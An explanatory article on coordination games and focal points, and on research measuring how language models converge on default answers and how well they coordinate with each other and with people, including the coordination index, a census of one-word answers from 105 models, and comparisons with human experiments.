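# Focal points and default conventions of language models in coordination games

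## Coordination games, focal points and how agreement is measured

In a coordination game, players do best by making compatible choices, and more than one compatible combination exists. Drivers choosing which side of the road to use play one, as do two friends who have lost each other in a city and want to meet. People solve such problems every day, often without communicating. In the past few years, researchers have begun to give the same kind of problem to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models increasingly work as agents alongside people and other models, and they cannot always confer first. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) lists search and rescue, software engineering and scheduling as cases where an agent has to anticipate which choice will look natural to the others.

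In the simplest form of the problem, two players who cannot communicate each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if the numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers, 100 match, so players who answer at random will win about once in a hundred attempts.

Game theory's standard tool here is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If both players name 37, either would lose the prize by switching, so that pair is an equilibrium, as are the other 99 matching pairs. Mismatched pairs are not, because either player could win by switching to the other's number. But the players already knew that they wanted to match, and the payoffs give them no reason to prefer 37 to 64. Thinking harder does not obviously help, because Ann should name whatever she expects Bob to name, Bob should name whatever he expects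 Ann to name, and neither has an independent basis for those expectations. Even random choice is an equilibrium. If Bob is equally likely to name any number, each of Ann's possible answers has a one in 100 chance of winning, so she cannot gain by changing how she chooses.

People do a good deal better. As Aharon and colleagues note, they often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

### Focal points and conventions

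A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option players converge on without communicating because each expects it to stand out to the others. The economist Thomas Schelling named the concept in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) recounts the best-known example. Schelling asked students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate beforehand, and many chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. The station is no better a meeting place than any other where both might turn up, but it is salient, meaning that it stands out for reasons other than its payoff. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* quotes Schelling as writing that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key".

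Whether players recognize the same focal point depends on who they are. New Yorkers who never take a train through Grand Central might well choose a different meeting place. Schelling compared working out a focal point by analysis to using a computer to find out whether a joke will be funny. Aharon and colleagues formalize this dependence on the players by giving each one a salience function, which scores how much each equilibrium stands out to that player. If there are two equilibria and two players score them in opposite orders, no unique focal point exists, however strongly one option stands out to each player.

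The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's games in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. On that account, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group. For example, some groups greet by shaking hands, others by bowing or kissing on the cheek, and any of these would do if the group settled on it. Conventions are arbitrary, or "up to us" as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, because neither human nature nor the outside world fixes them. A working definition of a convention for both people and machines is an arbitrary choice that members of a group keep making because they expect the others to make it.

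A convention differs from a focal point in that it is a choice people keep making. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* credits Lewis with starting the analysis of games that a population plays repeatedly. Strangers who meet only once have no joint history, so whatever singles out an option must come from what they brought with them or from how the task presents the options. In repeated play, the history itself can single out an option. Suppose a hundred people repeatedly pair off for the number game, and an early pair happens to match on 64. Both now have a reason to try 64 with their next partners, who then have a reason to try it with theirs. The group may finish with everyone saying 64, a number that hardly anyone would have named at the start. It may equally finish on 50 because a third of its members started there. The final state looks much the same in both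 cases, so only a record of the opening choices can distinguish an accident of history from a focal point that was present all along.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

Two people can also give the same answer without trying to. Strangers who both like chocolate will both order it without coordinating. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared what people pick when they aren't trying to match anyone with what similar people pick when they are. According to the American Economic Association article, people answered items such as "name a year" or "name a city in England". Many of those who simply gave the first answer that came to mind named the year of their birth or their home town. Others could earn money by matching an anonymous partner, and most of them answered 1990, then the current year, and London. A person's own birth year comes to mind easily, but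 it is nearly useless for matching a stranger of unknown age. People who answered 1990 had to set their first thought aside and look for one that their partner would share.

Later experiments use three instructions. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, gave them to people, and Aharon and colleagues rewrote them for language models. Under "pick", the player chooses an option and earnings depend on that choice alone. Under "guess", the player predicts what a partner will choose and earns points for being right. Under "coordinate", both players earn points only if they choose the same option. In Aharon and colleagues' example, the options are five times of the week, each worth 10 points, so the payoffs favour none of them. A model's answers under "pick" show its default, the answer it gives most often when nothing in the task favours any answer.

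"Guess" is there because theorists disagree about how people coordinate. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, a player predicts what the partner would choose without reflection and responds to that, so coordinators should make roughly the same choices as guessers. According to the theory of team reasoning, a player looks for a rule that would serve both players if both followed it, which can lead to a different choice. Given four famous films and one obscure one, few people would pick the obscure film or guess that a stranger had picked it, but two players could both think of the rule "take the odd one out". Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments, of which one favoured cognitive hierarchy theory and the other favoured team reasoning.

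If answers scatter under "pick" and converge under "coordinate", players are adjusting to a partner. Similar answers under both instructions are harder to interpret, as an experiment on word choice shows. Sontuoso and Bhatia (2021), in *A notion of prominence for games with natural-language labels*, proposed that common words act as focal points, and measured how common a word is by its frequency in the Google Books collection. Participants chose among options such as paprika, curry and chili. Those asked only to pick a word chose the most frequent one about as often as those trying to match a partner. That comparison leaves open whether the coordinators were choosing out of habit. The same words were also used in a hide-and-seek game, in which hiders tried to avoid the seeker's choice. Hiders chose the frequent word less often than seekers did, and seekers chose it less often than coordinators.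 People were therefore using frequency deliberately, and the coordinators' first thought happened to be a good choice for matching. When a player's "pick" and "coordinate" answers agree, the player may have ignored the partner or may have found no reason to change, and a task with a different incentive is needed to distinguish the two.

The same researchers varied who the partner was. Of the three words above, "curry" is the most frequent in British English and the least frequent in American English, where "chili" is the most frequent. Residents of each country tended to choose words that are more common in their own country's English, but less so when they knew that their partner lived in the other country.

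In their "guess" instruction for models, Aharon and colleagues tell the model that it is paired with another language model and must guess what that model chooses. They don't say whether the partner is picking freely, guessing in turn or trying to match. If the model answers as though the partner is trying to match, its task is effectively the same as in the "coordinate" condition. Close agreement between the two conditions is therefore weak evidence for either theory of how models reason.

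### The coordination index

To compare groups, experimenters need a number for how much their members agree. The usual one is the coordination index, the probability that two randomly drawn players chose the same option. Let n be the number of players and m_j the number who chose option j. The chance that the first player drawn chose option j is m_j / n. With that player removed, the chance that the second also chose it is (m_j − 1) / (n − 1). Multiplying the two and adding up over all the options gives

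CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If ten players split 7, 2, 1 and 0 over four options, the index is (7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0) / (10 × 9) = 44/90, or about 0.49. Two of these players drawn at random therefore choose the same option about half the time.

Whether 0.49 is impressive depends on how many options there were. Players who choose uniformly at random among four options match a quarter of the time on average, and among a hundred options one time in a hundred. Experimenters therefore often report a normalised index, which is CI times the number of options. Random choice then gives about 1 whatever the length of the list, and the ten players above score 1.96, nearly twice the chance rate. Here is how other splits of ten players over four options compare:

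| Split | CI | Normalised CI |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7, 3, 0, 0 | 0.53 | 2.13 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 0.49 | 1.96 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.47 | 1.87 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

In the three middle rows, the same seven players give the modal (most common) answer. The rows differ only in whether the remaining three players agree with each other. The bottom row shows that a small group can score below 1 when its answers are spread almost evenly. The normalised index also cannot exceed the number of options, so comparisons between long and short lists can be misleading. On a list of a hundred options, a score of 1.96 would mean that two players match about one time in fifty.

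The index also ignores which option the players agree on. If ten copies of one laboratory's model all answer 7 and ten copies of another's all answer 42, each group has a perfect index of 1, but a pair with one member from each group never matches. The index for all twenty together is 0.47, which looks like moderate agreement but describes neither the pairs within a group nor the pairs across groups.

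### Self-play, cross-play and options without names

Researchers distinguish these cases by reporting results for two kinds of pairing. Self-play pairs a model with a copy of itself, and cross-play pairs it with an independently developed model or policy (an agent's rule for what to do in each situation). The terms come from work on game-playing agents, which can also train through self-play, improving by playing both sides.

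Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed how much the two results can differ. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or rank. The top score is 25. Twelve agents trained by one self-play method averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 when paired with one another across training runs, because each run had produced its own code for hints. For example, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner from another run took the hint as "play your second card".

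Hu and colleagues designed other-play, a training method, to prevent this failure. It looks for choices that two agents can still agree on when the names of the options carry no shared meaning. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and both earn 1 point if they pull the same one. Without labels, they can only choose at random, so they expect 0.1 points. Suppose one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. Players who choose among the other nine still have to guess and expect only 0.11 points. The 0.9-point lever is the only one that differs from the rest, so both players can find it without a label and earn 0.9 points. Agents trained by ordinary self-play instead settle on one of the 1-point levers, which earns full marks with their training partner but fails with a stranger.

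Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from all those that leave the game unchanged, such as a reshuffling of Hanabi's colours. A code that relies on one particular colour fails after the reshuffling, so training favours strategies that still work. In Hanabi, other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged at 23.93. Training agents to predict whether a card is playable raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Some private codes remained, such as one agent's use of a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which reshuffling the colours does not affect.

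Applying this idea to the number game gives a sense of how much labels help players match. If the numbers were blank tokens, two players could match at most one time in a hundred. If players knew the order of the tokens but not which end was which, they couldn't tell 1 from 100 or 50 from 51. They could match at most half the time, and only if both had a reason to favour the same mirror pair, such as the two ends. With 99 tokens, one would be exactly in the middle, and both players could choose it every time. Any matching beyond what order alone allows comes from what the numbers mean to the people who use them.

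Language models are far from the blank-token case, because their options are words and numerals and they have learned from human writing. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In post-training, its developer trains it further, for instance on example replies and on rewards for good answers, until it behaves as an assistant. Models from different developers may have been pretrained on many of the same documents, which would give them shared cues, but each developer does its own post-training, which can make their answers differ.

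## One-word answers from 105 models

Telling whether models adjust to a partner requires knowing what they answer without one. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 96 short prompts to 105 language models from more than twenty laboratories. Ninety-five of the prompts name a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", and the other is "Pick a word". The categories range from fruit and tools to philosophers, virtues and car brands. No prompt mentions a partner, a prize or matching, so the task resembles the "pick" instruction without the points.

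Nearly every model answered each prompt eight times, each time in a new conversation with no system prompt (the instructions that developers usually place before a user's message). Parikh requested a temperature of 1.0, at which a model samples words according to its learned probabilities, so a model with no strong preference among trees could have named several in eight runs. A script reduced each reply to one word, merged plurals and spelling variants, and counted exact matches. About 78,000 answers were usable, most from September and early October 2026.

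### The defaults

The table gives the most common answer to twelve of the prompts with the most concentrated answers, followed by four with more varied answers. The last column is the share squared, which is the chance that two randomly drawn answers are both the most common one.

| Prompt | Most common answer | Share of all answers | Chance that two answers match on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a desert | Sahara | 99% | 0.98 |
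| a mineral | quartz | 98% | 0.96 |
| a constellation | Orion | 97% | 0.94 |
| a mountain | Everest | 96% | 0.92 |
| a mythological god | Zeus | 96% | 0.92 |
| a tree | oak | 95% | 0.90 |
| a tool | hammer | 95% | 0.90 |
| a rock | granite | 94% | 0.88 |
| a car brand | Toyota | 94% | 0.88 |
| an herb | basil | 93% | 0.86 |
| a flower | rose | 92% | 0.85 |
| a vegetable | carrot | 92% | 0.85 |
| "Pick a word" | serendipity | 46% | 0.21 |
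| a country | (spread over Japan, France and Canada) | 31% | 0.10 |
| a gemstone | diamond | 30% | 0.09 |
| a virtue | honesty | 23% | 0.05 |

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all answers, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. The top answer is seldom the most frequent word in ordinary text. For example, models answered "carrot" more often than "potato", although "potato" is the more common word.

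Two models asked to name a tree would thus match at least nine times in ten without trying to. The agreement on "Pick a word" is more striking because the models could choose any English word. They gave 122 different words, yet two models' answers match at least 21% of the time, compared with less than 1% for two players choosing at random from those 122 words.

When several answers are popular, the top answer's share can be a poor guide to how often two models match. Diamond made up only 30% of the gemstone answers, but sapphire made up 27%, ruby 21% and emerald 14%. Adding the squares of these four shares gives a matching chance of about 0.23, slightly better than for "Pick a word", where serendipity is the only popular answer. The top answer's share averages 63% over all 96 categories, so the average chance of a match is about 0.40 or more.

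### Whether the labs differ

To score individual models, Parikh uses answer-choice surprisal, which measures how unlikely a model's answers are among the answers of all the other models. For an answer a,

s(a) = −log₂[(count of a among the others + 1) / (number of the others' answers + number of distinct words)].

"Pick a word" drew 816 valid answers, 372 of them "serendipity". If a model answered "serendipity" in all eight runs, the other models gave 808 answers, 364 of them "serendipity". The scoring adds 1 to every count so that a word no other model gave still has a finite score. Each of the model's "serendipity" answers therefore scores −log₂(365/930), or about 1.35 bits. If a model answered "lantern" once and the others gave it 23 times, that answer scores about 5.3 bits. A word that no other model gave scores about 9.9 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers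 in all categories. Each extra bit means that its answers are typically half as likely among the other models.

The 53 models from leading US labs average 1.54 bits and the 27 from Chinese labs average 1.59. Models from the two countries evidently give many of the same answers, at least to prompts in English. If the Chinese labs' models had separate defaults, their scores would be clearly higher. An answer that only those models gave would score at least 2 bits, because for any one of them, the other 26 supply only about a quarter of the remaining answers.

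The most conformist model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 1.00 bits. Claude Opus 4.7 (1.12), Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash (1.13) and xAI's Grok 4.5 (1.17) are close behind, all of them general-purpose assistants from major labs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 1.24 and the Chinese lab Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 1.35. The least conformist are Microsoft's small Phi-4 (5.30), Hermes 4 70B (3.68) and DeepSeek v3.2 (3.23). About a third of Phi-4's answers came from no other model. The confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap, so small differences in rank mean little, but the broad order is robust. Rescoring every model against a field without its own relatives barely changes the ranking.

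The 87 models from major labs gave more concentrated answers than the 18 others, which are mostly small open models and models tuned to play characters, so small and unusual models do not create the agreement. "Serendipity" made up 49% of the first group's answers to "Pick a word" and 28% of the second's. The two groups still have the same top answer in 82 of the 96 categories.

### Models that leave the top answer

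A model can have a high divergence score because its answers vary widely between samples or because it consistently prefers an answer that other models don't. Parikh distinguished the two by asking again at temperature 0, at which a model should always give its most probable answer. Hosting services applied this setting for only 58 of the 105 models, but among those, the most divergent models gave answers closer to everyone else's. WizardLM-2, for example, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score in that run. Its most probable answers were ordinary, and its unusual ones had come from sampling.

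Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit, each in eight runs out of eight, while the usual answers across the field are cheddar and apple. Two copies of Fable 5 would match on gouda every time but would usually fail to match a model from another lab. On mango they would also match OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which gave that answer in all eight of its runs, so an unusual default can still be shared across labs.

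Mango is in fact what most models say when they don't say apple. It took 77% of the fruit answers other than apple, and the same holds elsewhere:

| Category | Usual answer | Most common alternative | Its share of the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| inventor | Edison | Tesla | 95% |
| condiment | ketchup | mustard | 91% |
| brand | Nike | Apple | 89% |
| vegetable | carrot | broccoli | 83% |
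| fruit | apple | mango | 77% |

Two models that both avoid ketchup would therefore still match on mustard at least 83% of the time. Answers also stay fairly concentrated when the prompt asks for something uncommon. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models to name "an unusual fruit", durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. Those two fruits alone give two models about a 31% chance of matching.

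Models from the same family resemble each other a little more than these shared rankings explain. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models for rare answers in common, allowing for how often each model leaves the top answer and how far down the shared ranking it goes when it does. No single pair stood out, although a test with 96 categories has little power. Pooling the pairs by family showed that the most similar other model was a relative for 56 of 93 models, compared with about 43 expected if relatives shared only those general tendencies.

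Differences of this size are enough to recognize a model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected one-token answers (a token is a word or a piece of one) from 165 models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, then checked a model's identity by comparing how often the model gave each answer. The error rate was 7.3% with the full set of prompts and 10.6% with about 120 queries. Models with the same most common answer can evidently still differ in how often they give it and in their other answers.

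### Other ways of asking

Asking for one word might itself push models towards stock answers, so Parikh repeated the prompts without that instruction and recorded the first answer each reply settled on. Oak took 94% of the one-word answers in this comparison and 95% of the free ones. For apple the figures were 83% and 84%, for blue 81% and 77%, and for rose 93% and 85%. Names of people changed more. Picasso led the one-word answers for "a painter" with 59%, while free replies most often began with Vincent van Gogh. The ranking of individual models was also less stable than the common defaults, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between the two versions.

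Programs usually request answers in a machine-readable format such as JSON, so this may be the more relevant case for agents that work with other agents. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) added "Reply with JSON only" to 31 of the prompts. The top answer stayed the same in 28 of them, and the models agreed on it more often. For "Pick a word", serendipity rose from 41% to 64% of answers, which raises the chance that two models both give it from 17% to 41%.

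The format affected individual defaults less predictably. Parikh identified 144 cases in which a model repeatedly gave an answer other than the usual one, and ran each case twenty times each in chat and JSON. JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 cases, often back to the usual one. GPT-5.6 Terra switched from mango to apple in all twenty JSON runs, while Fable 5 kept mango in nineteen. When asked for a colour, Fable 5 answered cerulean every time in JSON but never in chat. Two models that always match in chat may therefore give different answers every time when both use JSON.

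### Compared with people

People also favour certain answers, so some of the models' agreement might reflect how humans write about trees and tools. Parikh compared the models with data that Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky collected from US undergraduates around 2004. The students listed members of various categories, 20 of which also appear in the census. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's first responses. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Oak was the first tree listed by 31% of people.

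The models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it made up only 3 of 828 model answers. Tomato made up 11% of people's vegetable answers and 0.2% of the models', though the models may be right here, since a tomato is botanically a fruit.

When asked to "Name a country", by contrast, two thirds of the students named their own, the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers. Like the birth years in Mehta and colleagues' experiment, a student's own country is a fact about the person answering. But American students share it, so two of them would both name the United States about 44% of the time, while a student and a model would almost never both name it.

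The comparison is rough. The students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh counted only the first, while the models gave a single word. Six categories were worded differently in the student data, and Parikh reran those with the students' exact wording on only 44 models. The shared categories also tend to have an obvious typical member, and a more varied group of people would probably have given more varied answers.

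Each person answered once but each model answered eight times, so Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories where the full human distribution is available. The models' top answer then took 75% of their votes, while the people's top answer took 34% of theirs, so repeated runs do not explain the models' higher agreement. The two groups had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories, but 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one person had given.

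### Longer answers and the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from longer texts. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, from each of more than 70 models, and reports on 25 of the models in detail. It compared replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. The average similarity between different models' replies to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Replies by a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

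Comparing these scores with those of random pairs of replies overstates the agreement. Most random pairs answer different requests and share neither topic nor vocabulary, so they score only 0.1 to 0.2 and make 0.8 look very high. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks at replies that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original replies exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggested. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call the random pairs a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline".

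The two teams also disagree about the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues report that the replies fall into two visible groups, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each reply compares time to, using 2,150 replies from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%, while the rest used many other images. In a fresh sample from 15 newer models, a river appeared in 80.5% of replies. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

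The count of rivers is a better measure of matching than the similarity scores, because a river and a thief do not match, however similar their embeddings are. If 80.5% of replies mention a river, two replies chosen at random will both mention one about 65% of the time. The census uses exact matching, which doesn't require a threshold but only works for very short answers.

Jiang and colleagues had no human replies for comparison, and people have also long used a river as a metaphor for time. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Hatzel, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison, using prompts and human-written stories from an online writing forum. Stories by ten models were consistently more alike than stories by people, according to both human readers and three automatic methods. This result agrees with the census, though the task was very different.

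Longer texts from different models are similar mainly in content. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures, from meaning and vocabulary to the use of headings. Measured by embeddings, replies from two different models were almost as similar as two replies from the same model. Exact wording overlapped far less, and models differed most in how they open and close a reply. Two models asked to coordinate might therefore easily name the same river but not write the same sentence.

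### Successive releases

If newer models agree more, matching answers across labs should become easier. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found that the diversity of models' outputs, measured with embeddings, fell significantly over three years of releases. Qiu and colleagues also found convergence on that measure between 2024 and 2026, but not on most others. The distance between different models changed significantly on 21 measures, and on 14 of those it grew. Repeated replies from the same model became more alike on 17 of 22. These results suggest that copies of one model are becoming easier to match with each other, while models from different labs are converging only on the gist of their replies.

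As a separate check on short answers, Parikh used the census to follow six families of models (Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek) from release to release. Across the 58 models, surprisal tended to fall with later releases. The rank correlation between a model's place in its family's sequence and its surprisal was −0.27, where −1 would mean that every release scored lower than the one before. Gemini's surprisal fell most steadily, from 2.11 bits for 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for 3.6 Flash. GPT's fell from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The fall was clearest in categories that already had a dominant answer, where the families' oldest models averaged 1.04 bits and their newest 0.48.

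This trend is fragile, because a family's sequence mixes small models with large ones. Gemini's fall, for instance, runs from a Pro model to a Flash model. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen still became more conformist in this comparison, while DeepSeek moved up and down.

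Claude's scores fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, then rose unevenly. Fable 5 scores 1.76 and Sonnet 5.5 scores 1.98, but Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 score only 1.30 and 1.35. Excluding Claude restores a clear decline (−0.40 with tiers held constant), but Parikh chose that exclusion after seeing the data and treats the result as exploratory.

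## Human coordination tests given to models, and people paired with models

The census shows what models answer when they have no partner to match. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models a partner and compared the results with people's. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

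Each question lists a few options, such as five times of the week or five colours, and people answered under "pick", "guess" and "coordinate" instructions. In Amsterdam, people trying to match a partner agreed much more than people guessing a partner's choice (normalised coordination indices of 1.85 and 1.27), which fits team reasoning. In Nottingham, the two indices were close (2.18 and 1.98), as cognitive hierarchy theory predicts.

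Aharon and colleagues ran each question 90 times and shuffled the options, so that a habit of choosing, say, the second option would not look like agreement. They mainly used Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss, which are open-weight models that anyone can download. For the scores below, they merged the answers of three large Llama models and, separately, those of two large Qwen models, then averaged the normalised index over the questions. The last two columns show the scores after a prompt about local culture.

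| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
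| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Under "pick", people score barely above 1, the chance level, and the models score far higher. As in the census, the comparison favors the models because their answers include repeated runs of the same model, while each human answer came from a different person.

The lead shrinks once there is a reason to match. In Nottingham, people's index rises by 0.98 from "pick" to "coordinate", while Llama's rises by 0.29 and Qwen's by 0.15. People evidently change their answers for a partner, whereas most of the models' agreement comes from defaults they would have given anyway. People clearly did better than the models as a whole in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". The Llama and Qwen scores in the table are about equal to people's or slightly higher because models from one family agree with each other more than models in general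 do.

### Florida, Saturday night and money

On some questions, the models missed an answer that most people found. One of the Nottingham questions offers Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were guessing or coordinating chose Florida by a large margin. Aharon and colleagues attribute this to Florida's fame as a holiday destination, even among people who know little about American geography. The models almost always chose whichever option was listed first.

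Taking the first option is a reasonable rule if two agents see the same list in the same order, because they will always match. The prompt did not mention that the order might differ. But when the options are shuffled independently, two models that both follow the rule will match only one time in five. The models' written reasoning often included the justification that another language model would probably choose the first option too.

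Another question asks players to choose between winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing and a trophy. People trying to match mostly chose money. Their index was 4.33 out of 5, so two of them would match about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate, and their index was 2.71, which is a match rate of about 54%. Their index was slightly higher, at 2.80, when they were picking without trying to match.

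The models' most common answer was chocolate, and two runs matched 54% of the time, so money can have made up at most about 36% of their answers. A person paired with a model would therefore match at most about 38% of the time, less often than two models and less than half as often as two people.

When asked about times of the week, people who were guessing or coordinating overwhelmingly chose Saturday night over Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. In most conditions, the models split their answers between two of the five options, so they still matched each other reasonably well. In the "pick" condition, they agreed more than people did, because people's own preferences were spread across all five options.

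### Four cues that can disagree

Earlier work on focal points for computer agents suggests four properties that can make an option stand out. Aharon and colleagues define them as follows:

- **Uniqueness:** the option is the only one that has some property.
- **Uniqueness complement:** it is the only one that lacks some property.
- **Centrality:** it is the point around which the set of options is symmetric.
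- **Extremeness:** it has the most or the least of some feature.

Ontario is the only Canadian province in its list, and "win nothing" is the only option without a prize, but a list can contain several options that stand out. The Nottingham question offers 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. The year 2000 is the latest and is far from the other four, 1978 is the earliest, 1980 is in the middle, and 1979 is the only prime number. Many models chose 1979 because it is prime, although few people would notice that. People who were guessing mostly said 2000.

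Across the questions, models chose structurally central options more often than people did. Aharon and colleagues see this as one reason for the models' weaker results in Nottingham, where people relied more on what they knew about the options. Choosing a central option works well if the partner is also looking at the structure of the list, but helps little if the partner is thinking about something else, such as holidays in Florida.

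A prompt that defined the four cues and ranked them (uniqueness, extremeness, centrality, then the complement) was generally the least effective of the prompts. It lowered Llama's index for coordinating in Nottingham from 2.50 to 2.05. Ranking the cues doesn't help much if two models disagree about which property makes an option unique.

The GPT-oss models can reason at low, medium or high effort before they answer, but their agreement did not clearly improve with more effort either. The extra reasoning often just broke ties arbitrarily by taking the first option. It could also lead to an answer that had a good explanation but was too clever, because a partner would have to think of the same explanation to match it. Given the prompt about Nottingham's culture, GPT-oss-120B at high effort often chose 1978, because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year. It chose red from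 a list of colours because the club plays in red.

### Agreeing with people, not just with each other

Two other prompts raised the models' agreement more, though not always on the answers people chose. With a "saliency" prompt, which recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, the models almost always chose Ontario. Their coordination index was 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88, but people had agreed on Florida. On the prize question, the same prompt raised the models' index from 2.71 to 3.25 by moving them towards "win nothing", which would hardly ever match people's answer, money.

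The culture prompt described the model and its human partner as both being from Nottingham (or both from Amsterdam). This worked almost perfectly for the times of the week, where the models chose Saturday night in nearly all runs and scored 4.74, but it did not help them choose Florida. The original instructions described the partner as another language model, so some of the improvement may come from being told that the partner is human. Aharon and colleagues did not test that separately.

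To test how well people's answers matched those of GPT-oss-120B, the researchers mixed the two and measured how the index changed from that of people alone. With the plain "coordinate" instruction, adding the model's answers lowered the index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and by 0.87 in Nottingham, where it fell from about 2.18 to 1.31.

That is enough for a rough estimate of how often a person and the model would match. If half of the mixed answers came from people, then a quarter of all pairs are two people, a quarter are two runs of the model, and half are one of each. With M for the model's index with itself and X for the index of a person paired with the model,

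1.31 = ¼ × 2.18 + ¼ × M + ½ × X.

M should be at least about 1, its value if the model answered at random, so X can be at most about 1.03. So on average, a person and GPT-oss-120B matched no more often than two players choosing at random. If the model agreed with itself more often than chance, X was even lower.

The culture prompt reduced the loss from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam and from 0.87 to 0.49 in Nottingham. The saliency prompt removed the loss in Amsterdam but increased it to 1.04 in Nottingham. Prompts can therefore make models better partners for people, but a higher score among models does not reliably indicate this.

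### The Bargaining Table

In the questions so far, both players want the same thing. The Bargaining Table adds a conflict of interest. It is played on a 9 × 9 board with one square for each player and several discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two squares. If both assign a disc to the same square, that square's player earns the disc's value. If they disagree, each loses 20% of that value.

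In one of the games, Blue's square is on the left of the board and Yellow's is on the right. Of the five discs, the two nearer to Blue are worth 3 points each, and the three nearer to Yellow are worth 3, 1 and 2. If both players give each disc to the nearer square, each earns 6. If both claim everything, each loses 2.4. If only Blue claims everything, Blue earns 6 from the two nearer discs but loses 1.2 on the three disputed ones, and finishes with 4.8. So if Yellow follows the obvious rule, Blue earns more by following it too than by being greedy.

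Aharon and colleagues matched the GPT-oss models with choices that Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman had recorded from human players. These are the total payoffs across the games, with simple programmed strategies for comparison:

| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Human partner's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| A GPT-oss model | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| A cooperative program | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
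| A greedy program | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

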